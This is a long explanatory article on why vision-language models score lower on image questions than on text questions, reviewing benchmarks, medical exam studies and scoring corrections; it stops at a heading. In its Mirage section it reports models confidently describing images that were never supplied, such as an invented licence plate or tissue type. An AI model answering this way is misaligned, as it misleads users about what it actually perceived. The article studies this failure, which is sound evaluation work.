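# The Text-versus-Image Performance Gap in Vision-Language Models

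## How vision-language models take in text and images, and what the gap means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. The best-known chatbots now run on such models, so a user can photograph a bill or a page of homework and ask about it. VLMs usually answer more accurately when a question comes entirely in words than when it depends on a picture. For example, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *Same Task, Different Circuits* that the models count words in a list more reliably than they count objects in an image. Researchers have measured the difference on exam questions, chess positions, sheet music and pictures of plain text, but disagree about its cause.

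The gap matters in practice because a high score on typed questions may not carry over to scanned forms and charts. It also matters scientifically. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEAM* that a model able to solve problems in both text and images may still be doing two separate, narrow things without general understanding.

### From a picture to an answer

In one version of Nikankin and colleagues' counting task, the user types a list ("car flower banana...") and asks how many bananas it contains. In the other, the user supplies a picture of the same objects and types the same question.

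A tokenizer, a fixed program outside the neural network, cuts the typed list into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for the Gemma 4 models. The language model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers updates each vector using information from the vectors at other positions. The model then produces its answer one token at a time.

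A picture has no vocabulary to look up, so something has to compute its vectors. In most VLMs that is the job of a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors the language model can process. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for Gemma 3, the previous generation:

1. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches, with one vector for each.
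2. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16.
3. A matrix multiplication gives the remaining 256 vectors the same length as the language model's own word vectors.

The 256 results, called visual tokens, sit in the input sequence beside the typed question. The language model then handles them "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in describing Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

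A word token has an exact identity, whereas a visual token summarizes a region of the image. In Gemma 3 that region is a square 56 pixels wide, large enough to hold several short words of small print. Gemma 4 lets the user cap the number of visual tokens at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested one Gemma 4 model at all five settings on pictures 448 pixels wide. At the highest setting, each token covered about 14 × 14 pixels. Lower settings made each token cover a larger area, and this alone could change whether the model's answers followed coarse shapes or fine detail when the two conflicted.

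Tokenization can also distort typed text. Tang and colleagues found tokenizers splitting SMILES strings, a typed notation for molecules, into chemically meaningless fragments. They also saw models report nonexistent connections in images of network diagrams when a patch boundary fell near two crossing lines. Text accuracy is therefore a convenient reference point, but it doesn't measure what a model could do with perfect input.

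Training also treats the two kinds of token differently. A VLM generates only text, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training leaves visual tokens out of the loss, the error score that training reduces. The language model is therefore trained to predict words but never pieces of a picture. Many VLMs also start from a language model already trained on text alone. In others, such as Gemma 3, the language model's training includes images from the start, but Nikankin and colleagues note that the accuracy gap persists in these models too.

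Other VLMs process images differently from Gemma 3. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's later model compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model, so fine detail can reach the language model by more than one route. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It cuts the image into squares of 48 × 48 pixels and turns each into a token with a single matrix multiplication. Any explanation of the performance gap that blames the vision encoder has to account for models like this one.

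### Two quantities with one name

Papers on this subject use "modality gap" for two quantities ("modality" means the form of the input, text or image). One is the text-image gap, which is accuracy on text input minus accuracy on image input, in percentage points. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense.

The other is a distance between vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced it for CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP's training pushes the vector for a picture and the vector for its caption towards each other. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 pictures with captions, scaled every vector to length 1, and computed

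embedding gap = ‖ average image vector − average text vector ‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The answer was 0.82, on a scale where the largest possible value is 2. Despite the training, pictures and captions occupied two separate regions.

That calculation doesn't involve right or wrong answers. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture; it does not write answers. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) mentions that many VLMs have adopted this type of encoder. Measuring the text-image gap requires no access to vectors, so anyone can measure it on a commercial model through its public interface.

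Some papers combine the two. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) describes a single "modality gap" that includes the geometric separation, the late processing of images and the dominance of text, and attributes poor performance on visual tasks to it. Separation between vectors might reduce accuracy, but that needs its own evidence. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the embedding gap did not consistently raise or lower accuracy.

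### Gap, gain and agreement

Suppose two models each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. Each question has a typed version and a version that presents the same information in a picture.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the typed version | 80 | 80 |
| Right on the picture version | 60 | 60 |
| Right on the picture version with the picture removed | 35 | 50 |
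| Same option chosen in both versions | 78 | 51 |

The absolute gap, or plain text-image gap, is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points for both models. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines its gap the same way. The relative gap divides the absolute gap by text accuracy, giving 20 / 80 = 25%. This helps when comparing models that differ in general ability. A weaker model that scored 50% on text and 30% on images would have the same absolute gap but a relative gap of 40%.

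Neither figure means much when scores are close to the rate expected from guessing, which is 25% here. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, which also offered four options, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct scored 30.3% on text and 35.0% on images. Its negative gap doesn't show that it handles images well, because it could barely do the problems in either form.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced "multi-modal gain", which is a model's score with the image minus its score without it. Model A gains 25 points and Model B only 10, because Model B gets half the questions right without any image. Model B might be using hints in the wording, or it might have seen the questions during training. The gain is also a net figure, so a model that gains 15 points on some questions and loses 5 on others when the images are added would also show a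 gain of 10.

Cross-modal agreement is how often a model gives the same answer to the text and picture versions of a question, whether right or wrong. Suppose Model A's 60 correct picture answers are all on questions that it also gets right in text. It gets both versions wrong on 20 questions, choosing the same wrong option on 18 of them, so its agreement is 78% (60 + 18). Model B gets both versions right on 48 questions, only the text version on 32, only the picture version on 12, and neither on 8. It repeats its wrong answer on 3 of those 8, so its agreement is 51% (48 + 3). If each model could always use whichever version it answers correctly, Model A would stay at 80 correct answers and Model B would rise to 92. The gap alone doesn't show that Model B has abilities with pictures that it lacks with text.

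Some agreement comes free. Tang and colleagues work out how much to expect from two unconnected answerers that share the same accuracy. Their reasoning extends easily to unequal accuracies *a* and *b*. With four options, both are right with probability *ab*, and both land on the same wrong option with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/3, so

chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/3

For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 this gives 0.507. Model B's two sets of answers agree about as often as those of two strangers.

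Real models show the pattern in a milder form. Tang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74.3% on text and 59.1% on images, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63.5% and 48.2%. The gaps are almost identical, at 15.2 and 15.3 points, but agreement was 59.4% for Claude and 50.3% for GPT-4o. The chance formula predicts agreement of roughly 47% and 37%. Both models exceeded this by 12 or 13 points, so Claude's higher agreement seems to come from its higher accuracy rather than a closer link between how it handles text and images. Even the excess over chance is hard to interpret, since a question that is easy in both forms will produce matching answers without any such link.

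### Four test designs

Which of these measures a study can report depends on how it sets up the questions. Studies that look only at a model's answers use four designs:

- A split comparison sets accuracy on questions that have images against accuracy on other questions that have none, as when an exam includes a figure with only some of its problems.
- An image-withheld test asks an image question with the image removed, to see how much of the score survives.
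- A matched pair presents one question twice with the same information, once as text and once wholly or partly as an image, which may be rendered text (a picture of the words themselves), a diagram, or a photograph standing in for a word.
- A question that needs both sources puts part of the information in the picture and part in the text, and so tests integration, meaning the combination of the two to reach an answer that neither supports alone.

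Measuring cross-modal agreement requires matched pairs, in which a model answers the same question twice, once in text and once with an image replacing some or all of the text. How well these pairs test whether the model can combine text and images depends on how much of the second version is an image. If all of it is, a model could score 100% on both versions without ever combining a picture with a sentence. If a photograph replaces a single word, the model has to connect the photograph with the sentence around it, but it may only need to name the object and then proceed as if it had read the word.

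### Candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that image questions are harder than text questions or cover different topics. A geometry problem with a diagram differs from a history question without one in much more than the diagram. If this fully explained the gap, the gap would appear in split comparisons and disappear in matched pairs.

Alternatively, the model may misread the image, for example by missing a minus sign or counting four bananas where there are five. Errors should then increase as pictures become smaller, blurrier or more crowded. Sun and colleagues use a more direct check for pictures that contain text. The model first transcribes the picture, then answers from its own transcript without the picture. If misreading causes the gap, the transcript should contain the errors and accuracy should stay low. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a similar control to divide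 the gap into two parts. Suppose a model scores 80 from the original text, 76 from text extracted from the picture and 60 from the picture itself. Faulty extraction then accounts for 4 of the 20 points, and the other 16 need another explanation.

Text shortcuts are another possible cause of the gap. These are cues in the wording or answer options that give away the answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* found this question in an existing test: "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" A model that has learned to rely on such cues will do badly when the answer can only be found in the picture. Removing or swapping the picture should change few of its answers, and its mistakes should be plausible guesses, such as naming a common object in place of the unusual one shown. Shortcuts also raise scores on image questions, so a test full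 of them can make the gap look smaller than it is.

Sun and colleagues favour the explanation that the model reads the picture well enough but reasons less when the input is visual. If they are right, its answers to image questions should be shorter and skip intermediate steps. The gap should be wide on multi-step problems, such as arithmetic word problems, and narrow on simple recall questions. Getting the model to write out its working should recover much of the loss.

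Nikankin and colleagues look inside the network and argue that separate parts of the model process the picture and the typed list. They argue that the picture's vectors come to resemble those for the equivalent text only in the later layers, too late for the rest of the computation to make full use of them. Shanbhag and colleagues similarly argue that early layers work mainly on the text and leave the visual information until later. If this explanation is right, copying the picture's vectors from a late layer back into an early one should raise accuracy without retraining. Testing this requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

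Finally, the training data may contain too few examples of the format used in tests. Tests often show black type on a blank white canvas, which may be rare in training data, whereas pages from PDF files are plentiful. If so, the gap should depend heavily on font and layout, and shrink or even reverse for familiar kinds of document. A modest amount of extra training on the unfamiliar format should also close most of the gap without any change to the architecture.

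More than one of these explanations can be true, and one may cause another. A model might skip its working on image questions because its training included few worked solutions to problems posed as pictures. Several explanations also lead to the same predictions. For example, both misreading and unfamiliarity would explain a drop in accuracy when the same question appears in a handwriting font. The model's transcript of the question helps to separate them. A garbled transcript points to misreading, while an accurate one followed by a wrong answer means that the error arose after the model had read the words.

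## Exams that mix questions with and without images

Most medical studies of the text-image gap use a split comparison, because medical exams often include an image, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or an ECG, with only some of their questions. The design takes little work, since the questions and answer key usually exist already, and it works with any chatbot that accepts image uploads.

The drawback is that the two groups contain different questions, so the result lumps together at least three things:

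measured gap = loss from using an image + difference in difficulty + difference in testing procedure

Only the first of these concerns how well a model handles pictures. Readers can't determine its size from a study that reports only two accuracies.

### Radiology questions for medical students

Bakhsh and Ageely (2026), in *Enhancing medical education with AI*, ran a typical study of this kind and are unusually open about its limits. Two assistant professors of radiology at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia wrote 120 new questions at the level of a fourth-year medical exam. Sixty were text only, and the other 60 each came with an anonymized medical image, such as an X-ray, CT scan or ultrasound. Every question had four options and one correct answer. Because the questions were new, they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

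Between 23 August and 2 September 2025, the researchers asked seven chatbots all 120 questions through their public interfaces and recorded their first answer to each question.

| System | Text questions right (of 60) | Image questions right (of 60) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 59 | 45 | 23.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 58 | 40 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek | 58 | 40 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT-5 Plus (paid) | 57 | 39 | 30.0 |
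| ChatGPT-5 | 57 | 38 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 35 | 33.3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 56 | 34 | 36.7 |

The seven systems averaged 95.2% on text questions and 64.5% on image questions, a gap of 30.7 points. All seven did much worse on the image questions, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The study gives good evidence of a gap on these questions, but little evidence about how the systems rank or which has the smallest gap. Claude 4 answered 104 of the 120 questions correctly, against 90 for Gemini and Copilot. But none of the 21 pairs of systems showed a statistically significant difference after Bakhsh and Ageely corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 60 image questions, a score of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 54% to 77%.

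### What else differed between the two sets

The most serious omission is a human comparison group. Bakhsh and Ageely did not test the questions on students, so the image questions may simply have been harder. If students had scored 85% on the text questions and 70% on the image questions, for example, they would have shown 15 points of the 30.7-point gap too, leaving about 16 points specific to the chatbots.

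Bakhsh and Ageely cite a study by Salvador and colleagues in which ChatGPT scored 61% on an image-based radiology exam for third-year students, while the students averaged 78%. Without a matching set of text questions, it's hard to know how much of that gap came from the images.

Accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of questions, even when every question has an image. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image-based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, gave four chatbots 208 image questions from an Australian medical school. They asked each question three times and counted it as correct only if the chatbot was right every time. Accuracy was 12 to 17 points higher on questions that offered answer choices than on those that required a written answer. It was also 10 to 15 points higher when the chatbot only had to recognize something than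 when it also had to reason about it. Two sets of image questions from the same course could therefore show quite different gaps when compared with the same text questions.

Bakhsh and Ageely gave every question four options, which removes the first of those problems. They also labelled each question as testing knowledge or skill, and 40 of the 60 image questions tested skill, compared with 31 of the 60 text questions. They warn that this imbalance may explain part of the gap.

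Their own results suggest that it explains very little. The published totals and regression coefficients together imply roughly these accuracies:

| | Knowledge questions | Skill questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 99.5% | 91% |
| Image | 60% | 67% |

Skill questions were harder than other questions in the text set but, if anything, slightly easier than others in the image set. Giving the image set the text set's mix of questions would lower its accuracy by about a point and widen the gap, while giving the text set the image set's mix would narrow the gap by about a point. However, the labels are coarse, and two questions labeled "skill" can differ greatly in difficulty.

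The researchers also sent the text questions in batches of ten and the image questions one at a time. A chatbot might do worse when it has to answer ten questions at once, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. It might also do better because it sees related questions together. Nobody tested either possibility, although sending all the questions one at a time would have done so.

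Finally, the study did not test the models on the image questions with the images withheld, so some of the correct answers may have come from text shortcuts. Shortcuts raise the score on image questions, so the gap should understate the models' difficulty with images, although Bakhsh and Ageely suggest it could overstate it. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* includes this control, with Japanese radiology questions asked both with and without their images.

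### How DeepSeek scored 40 out of 60

One row of the results is odd. DeepSeek answered 40 image questions correctly, as many as ChatGPT-4o, yet it probably couldn't see the images.

Bakhsh and Ageely say they tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, but DeepSeek (2025) announced that version on 22 September 2025, 20 days after the testing ended. The researchers more likely tested its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1, and may have taken the newer name from the website when they wrote up the results. The specification in Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1* lists text as the only input and images as "not supported".

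Other researchers treated DeepSeek's models as text-only both before and after the test. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (*Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, 2026) used the public website in March 2025 and gave DeepSeek-R1 no image questions because it did not support them. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (*Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, 2026) classed the later DeepSeek-V3.2 as text-only and gave it only the written part of an American radiology exam.

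The DeepSeek app let users upload pictures, which may explain how the researchers submitted the questions. DeepSeek (2025) listed "File upload & text extraction" among the app's features at its launch that January. TechNode's *DeepSeek begins limited testing of vision mode* (2026) reports that the company began testing a true vision mode only on 29 April 2026, and that the earlier feature was a form of optical character recognition, which picks out printed letters and numbers. If so, the model would have received any lettering on an X-ray uploaded in August 2025, but nothing about the bones. This is an inference, because neither date falls within the test window, but the evidence from before and after the window supports it. DeepSeek's *Files API* now accepts image files, so the limit no longer applies.

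A score of 40 out of 60 (66.7%) on the Saudi questions is about what one would expect from the wording alone. Guessing among four options would yield only about 15 correct answers, but exam questions usually describe a patient, and the description can be enough. In *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions*, Requena, Rizzi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's web version between March and June 2025 on 218 image questions from a Brazilian medical exam, also with four options each. It answered 142 correctly (65.1%) with the images and 149 (68.3%) without them. Some of the images were tables and graphs, from which software could extract words and numbers. But DeepSeek also scored 72.4% on the 58 questions with X-rays and other scans, which contain little text to extract.

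If DeepSeek saw no images, its 30-point gap doesn't measure how well it interprets them. Leaving it out hardly affects the average, since the other six systems scored 95.0% on text questions and 64.2% on image questions. More troublingly, although DeepSeek probably saw no images, it did slightly better on image questions than the average of the six systems that could see them.

The other systems may still have used the pictures. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o had equal totals but got different questions right. Bakhsh and Ageely publish a McNemar statistic for each pair of systems, which depends on how many questions only one of the two answered correctly. For this pair it is 0.0417, or 1/24, which implies 24 such questions, 12 that only ChatGPT-4o got right and 12 that only DeepSeek did. Each system missed just two text questions, so at most four of the 24 were text questions and at least 20 were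 among the 60 image questions. ChatGPT-4o may well have used the images on some of these, but only a test with the images removed could show how many.

### Other exams, other gaps

Two more studies show how much the result depends on the questions. *Evaluating the performance of DeepSeek-V3, Doubao, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and iFLYTEK Spark* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Chinese national nursing licensing exam. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 298 radiology questions in Chinese and English.

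| Exam | System | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing (240 text, 80 image) | iFLYTEK Spark | 92.1% | 61.3% | 30.8 |
| | ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 93.3% | 47.5% | 45.8 |
| | Doubao | 94.6% | 47.5% | 47.1 |
| Radiology (100 text, 198 image) | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 85.9% | 12.1 |
| | Doubao | 87.0% | 74.7% | 12.3 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 85.0% | 66.2% | 18.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 71.7% | 19.3 |
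| | Yuanbao | 90.0% | 63.6% | 26.4 |

Both studies tested Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Yang and colleagues tested it in January 2026, and Liu and colleagues between mid-December 2025 and the end of January. Its gap was 47 points on the nursing questions and 12 on the radiology questions. Both teams had its reasoning mode switched on, though they may have used different versions or other settings. The difference in questions is the more obvious explanation, so a figure for Doubao's text-image gap is nearly meaningless without the name of the exam.

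One problem with the nursing study is that its text questions came from the real 2025 exam, whereas its image questions were simulations from a publisher of preparation materials. Copyright restrictions made the real image questions unavailable. Yang and colleagues at one point describe the image questions as versions of "these same items", but they are different questions. The exam questions had also been in print for some time before the tests, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If they had seen more of the real exam than of the simulations, that alone would widen the gap.

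Differences in question format explain little of the gap. The exam has standalone questions, questions about a single case, and groups of questions that share a case, and their proportions differed slightly between the text and image sets. Reweighting the image results to match the text set changes each system's image accuracy by less than two points. That leaves the images themselves, the publisher's judgment of suitable difficulty, or familiarity with the real exam to explain most of the gap.

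Some of the nursing figures are also unreliable. Yang and colleagues report 38 correct image answers for Doubao in their main results, but their breakdown by case and non-case questions adds up to 44. The higher figure would reduce Doubao's gap from 47 to 40 points. They also describe all 240 exam questions as text-only, although their classification lists six with images. iFLYTEK Spark gave no answer to seven image questions, which count as errors in the table. These problems would not close gaps of 30 points or more, but they make small differences between the systems hard to trust. DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.9% on the text questions, and the researchers gave it no image questions because they classed it as text-only.

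Liu and colleagues did find reliable differences between systems. Gemini 3 Pro beat all four others on image questions, a result that would have been hard to detect with Bakhsh and Ageely's 60 questions. But the questions with and without images differed in more than the images. The collection included 71 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series built around pictures, so the image questions came partly from sources with a different style and purpose. Some of the public questions could also be found online, almost word for word. Like the others, Liu and colleagues did not test the image questions with the images removed.

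To find out where the models went wrong, two radiologists read the reasoning that accompanied each answer to an image question and judged whether the model had recognized the type of scan, the part of the body, the abnormality and its location. All five systems scored 99% or more on scan type and body part. Their scores for spotting the abnormality ranged from 68.2% for Yuanbao to 88.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and each score was within six points of that system's accuracy on the questions. This fits the idea that models lose marks mainly by missing the crucial detail in a scan.

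However, the radiologists based their judgments on what the models wrote, and a model can write about an abnormality it has guessed from the patient's symptoms. Every system scored higher for locating the abnormality than for identifying it, which hints at such guessing. The radiologists credited Yuanbao with the right location in 168 answers but the right abnormality in only 135, so at least 33 answers correctly located an abnormality that the model had failed to identify. The wording of some questions may have revealed the location.

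As in the Saudi study, it is unclear how Yuanbao processed the images. Liu and colleagues ran this chatbot, made by the Chinese company Tencent, with its DeepSeek-R1 option selected, but Eminovic and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 did not accept images. Tencent may have used another model to turn each picture into a written description first. That would explain how Yuanbao identified the type of scan in all 198 cases, although the questions may often have mentioned it. If Tencent did this, Yuanbao's 26-point gap reflects the quality of the descriptions as much as DeepSeek-R1's own abilities.

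In some exams the gap is small or even negative. Huang and colleagues cite a study of the Japanese national medical exam in which four models from 2023 and 2024 scored only 6 to 13 points higher on 591 text questions than on 199 image questions. GPT-4o, one of the four, had a gap of about 12 points there and 30 points in the Saudi study.

Two breast-imaging studies that Bakhsh and Ageely cite found opposite gaps for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the study by Güneş and colleagues, it scored 90% on text questions and 59% on questions about breast ultrasound images. In Beşler's study, which used different questions, it scored 59.3% on text and 72.9% on images. The reversal more likely comes from the questions than from the model's ability to interpret breast images. Beşler's text questions may have been hard, or the image questions may have been easy or given away their answers.

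### Working out image accuracy from two published scores

Outside medicine, some tests mix the two kinds of question but have no separate published scores for them. A prominent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts in many academic fields. About 14% of its questions include an image. Developers may report a score for the full set, the text-only subset, or both. A model that can't accept images can be scored only on the text-only subset.

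When both scores are available for the same model, simple algebra gives the missing one. Let *F* be accuracy on the full set, *T* accuracy on the text-only questions, *I* accuracy on the image questions and *s* the share of questions with images. The full score is a weighted average:

*F* = (1 − *s*)*T* + *sI*

Rearranging this gives

text-image gap = *T* − *I* = (*T* − *F*) / *s*

Suppose 14% of an exam's questions include images, and a model scores 42% on the text-only questions and 40% on the full set. The two scores differ by only 2 points, but the gap between text-only and image accuracy is 2 / 0.14, or 14.3 points, which puts image accuracy at 27.7%. Even a large weakness on images barely lowers the full score because so few questions include them. If the model got every image question wrong, it would still score 36% overall.

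Dividing by a share as small as 0.14 also multiplies any error in *T* − *F* by about seven. If the developer has rounded both scores to whole numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and the gap anywhere from 7 to 21. If the scores are given to one decimal place, the gap is between 13.6 and 15.0.

The gap is easier to estimate from rounded scores when a large share of the questions include images, as 66% of the radiology questions that Liu and colleagues used do. Gemini 3 Pro's rounded scores were 98% on text questions and 90% overall, which gives a gap of 8 / 0.66, or about 12.1 points. That matches the gap in the table. If only 14% of the questions had included images, the same performance on each type would have produced an overall score of 96.3%. Rounding that to 96% would have given an estimate of 14.3 points.

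Rounding is only one source of error. The calculation also assumes that both scores come from the same run of the same model, with the same settings and marking method. If they come from separate runs, and chance alone raises one score by one point, the estimated gap moves by seven points. A difference in settings, such as allowing web search in only one run, could easily move the gap further and might even reverse its sign.

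Exact counts from a single run would remove these errors, but the small number of image questions would still leave uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam has only about 350, so an image accuracy of 28% would have a margin of error of roughly five points either way. They are also different questions from the other 2,150 and cover a different mix of subjects, so the result would still be a split comparison.

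## Image questions asked without the image

When a model answers image questions without the images, any accuracy above the guessing rate must come from the wording, the answer options or the model's memory. In 2024, two projects used such tests to remove questions that didn't need their pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reported that Google's text-only GeminiPro scored 42.9% without images on MMMU, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, where guessing would give about 22%. The version that could see the images scored only 44.4%. The paper introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 existing image questions chosen by hand from those that no more than two of eight language models could answer from text alone. MMMU-Pro started from MMMU and dropped the questions that text-only models could solve.

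### The Mirage study

Filters like these remove only the questions that models of the time can answer without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could answer 48% of MMMU-Pro without the images.

Their first experiment used Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that don't exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" The researchers gave the models no hint that the pictures were missing, then had GPT-5 judge whether each reply mentioned the absent image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent picture more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. It reads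 just like an answer about a real picture, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in the model's internal activity.

The rate depends on the setting. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in testing, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, unless the user claimed to have attached it. The 60% figure therefore applies more to automated systems in which an upload fails than to ordinary chatbot use.

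Next, the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 six established tests: MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about videos (Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and sets on radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM). Each model took each test with the images and again without them. The prompts stayed the same, so the second run still included instructions to use the missing images. The "mirage score" is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Averaged over the six tests, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%.

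Asadi and colleagues also write that every model scored more points without images than it gained when they added the images. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

A third experiment tested how well a model could answer one test's questions from their wording alone. The researchers trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Alibaba released it about nine months before the test came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more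 than 10% on average.

The comparison is uneven because only the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. It shows that ReXVQA's wording contains enough clues for a very high score, but not that the frontier models relied on them.

In the last comparison, the researchers either left out the image without telling GPT-5.1, as before, or told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three tests they tried when they told it. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

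Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. A simpler explanation may be that the word "guess" makes the model put less effort into its answer. Testing one model with one wording can't show which explanation is right. Either way, filtering a test by asking models to guess will miss some questions that they can answer without the image.

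### Correcting the mirage score for chance

The mirage score gives a model credit for lucky guesses. Let *W* be accuracy with the image, *N* accuracy without it and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing:

mirage score = *N* / *W*

corrected score = (*N* − *c*) / (*W* − *c*)

Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 50% without on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 50 / 80, or 0.63. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing from both scores gives a corrected mirage score of 25 / 55, or 0.45. If the model guesses at random on every question it can't solve, it must solve about 73% of the questions to score 80%, but only 33% to score 50%. Removing the images therefore reduces the number of questions it can solve by more than half.

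Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to correct nine of their scores. MMMU-Pro has four options per question here, and the other two tests have five.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
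| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47, so models keep nearly half of their above-chance accuracy without images. This is a serious problem for tests of vision, but the share is well below 70% to 80%.

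The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that scores 75% with the images and 50% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 0.67. Asadi and colleagues found that removing the images lowers accuracy least on medical benchmarks, and suggest that medicine depends heavily on statistics such as how common each disease is. For VQA-RAD, the yes-or-no format is another likely reason.

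### Clues in the questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for clues that let models answer without the image. They collected 7,706 questions from six medical image tests and gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

They then edited the options to remove particular clues, keeping the image and the correct answer the same. In 306 questions, the correct option was conspicuously long or detailed, and evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. In another 101 questions, only the correct option had a distinctive phrase about something like location or direction, and removing that clue lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. In a third set, removing words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options look implausible lowered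 accuracy by 3.5 points.

The edits may also have made the content of the wrong options more believable. Wang and colleagues checked whether the questions had become harder overall by tracking which options the models switched to. After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. So the models were responding to the edited options in particular, though not necessarily to their length alone.

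Memory of the tests may also help models answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that the model had learned something about these tests during training.

### Filtering out the answerable questions

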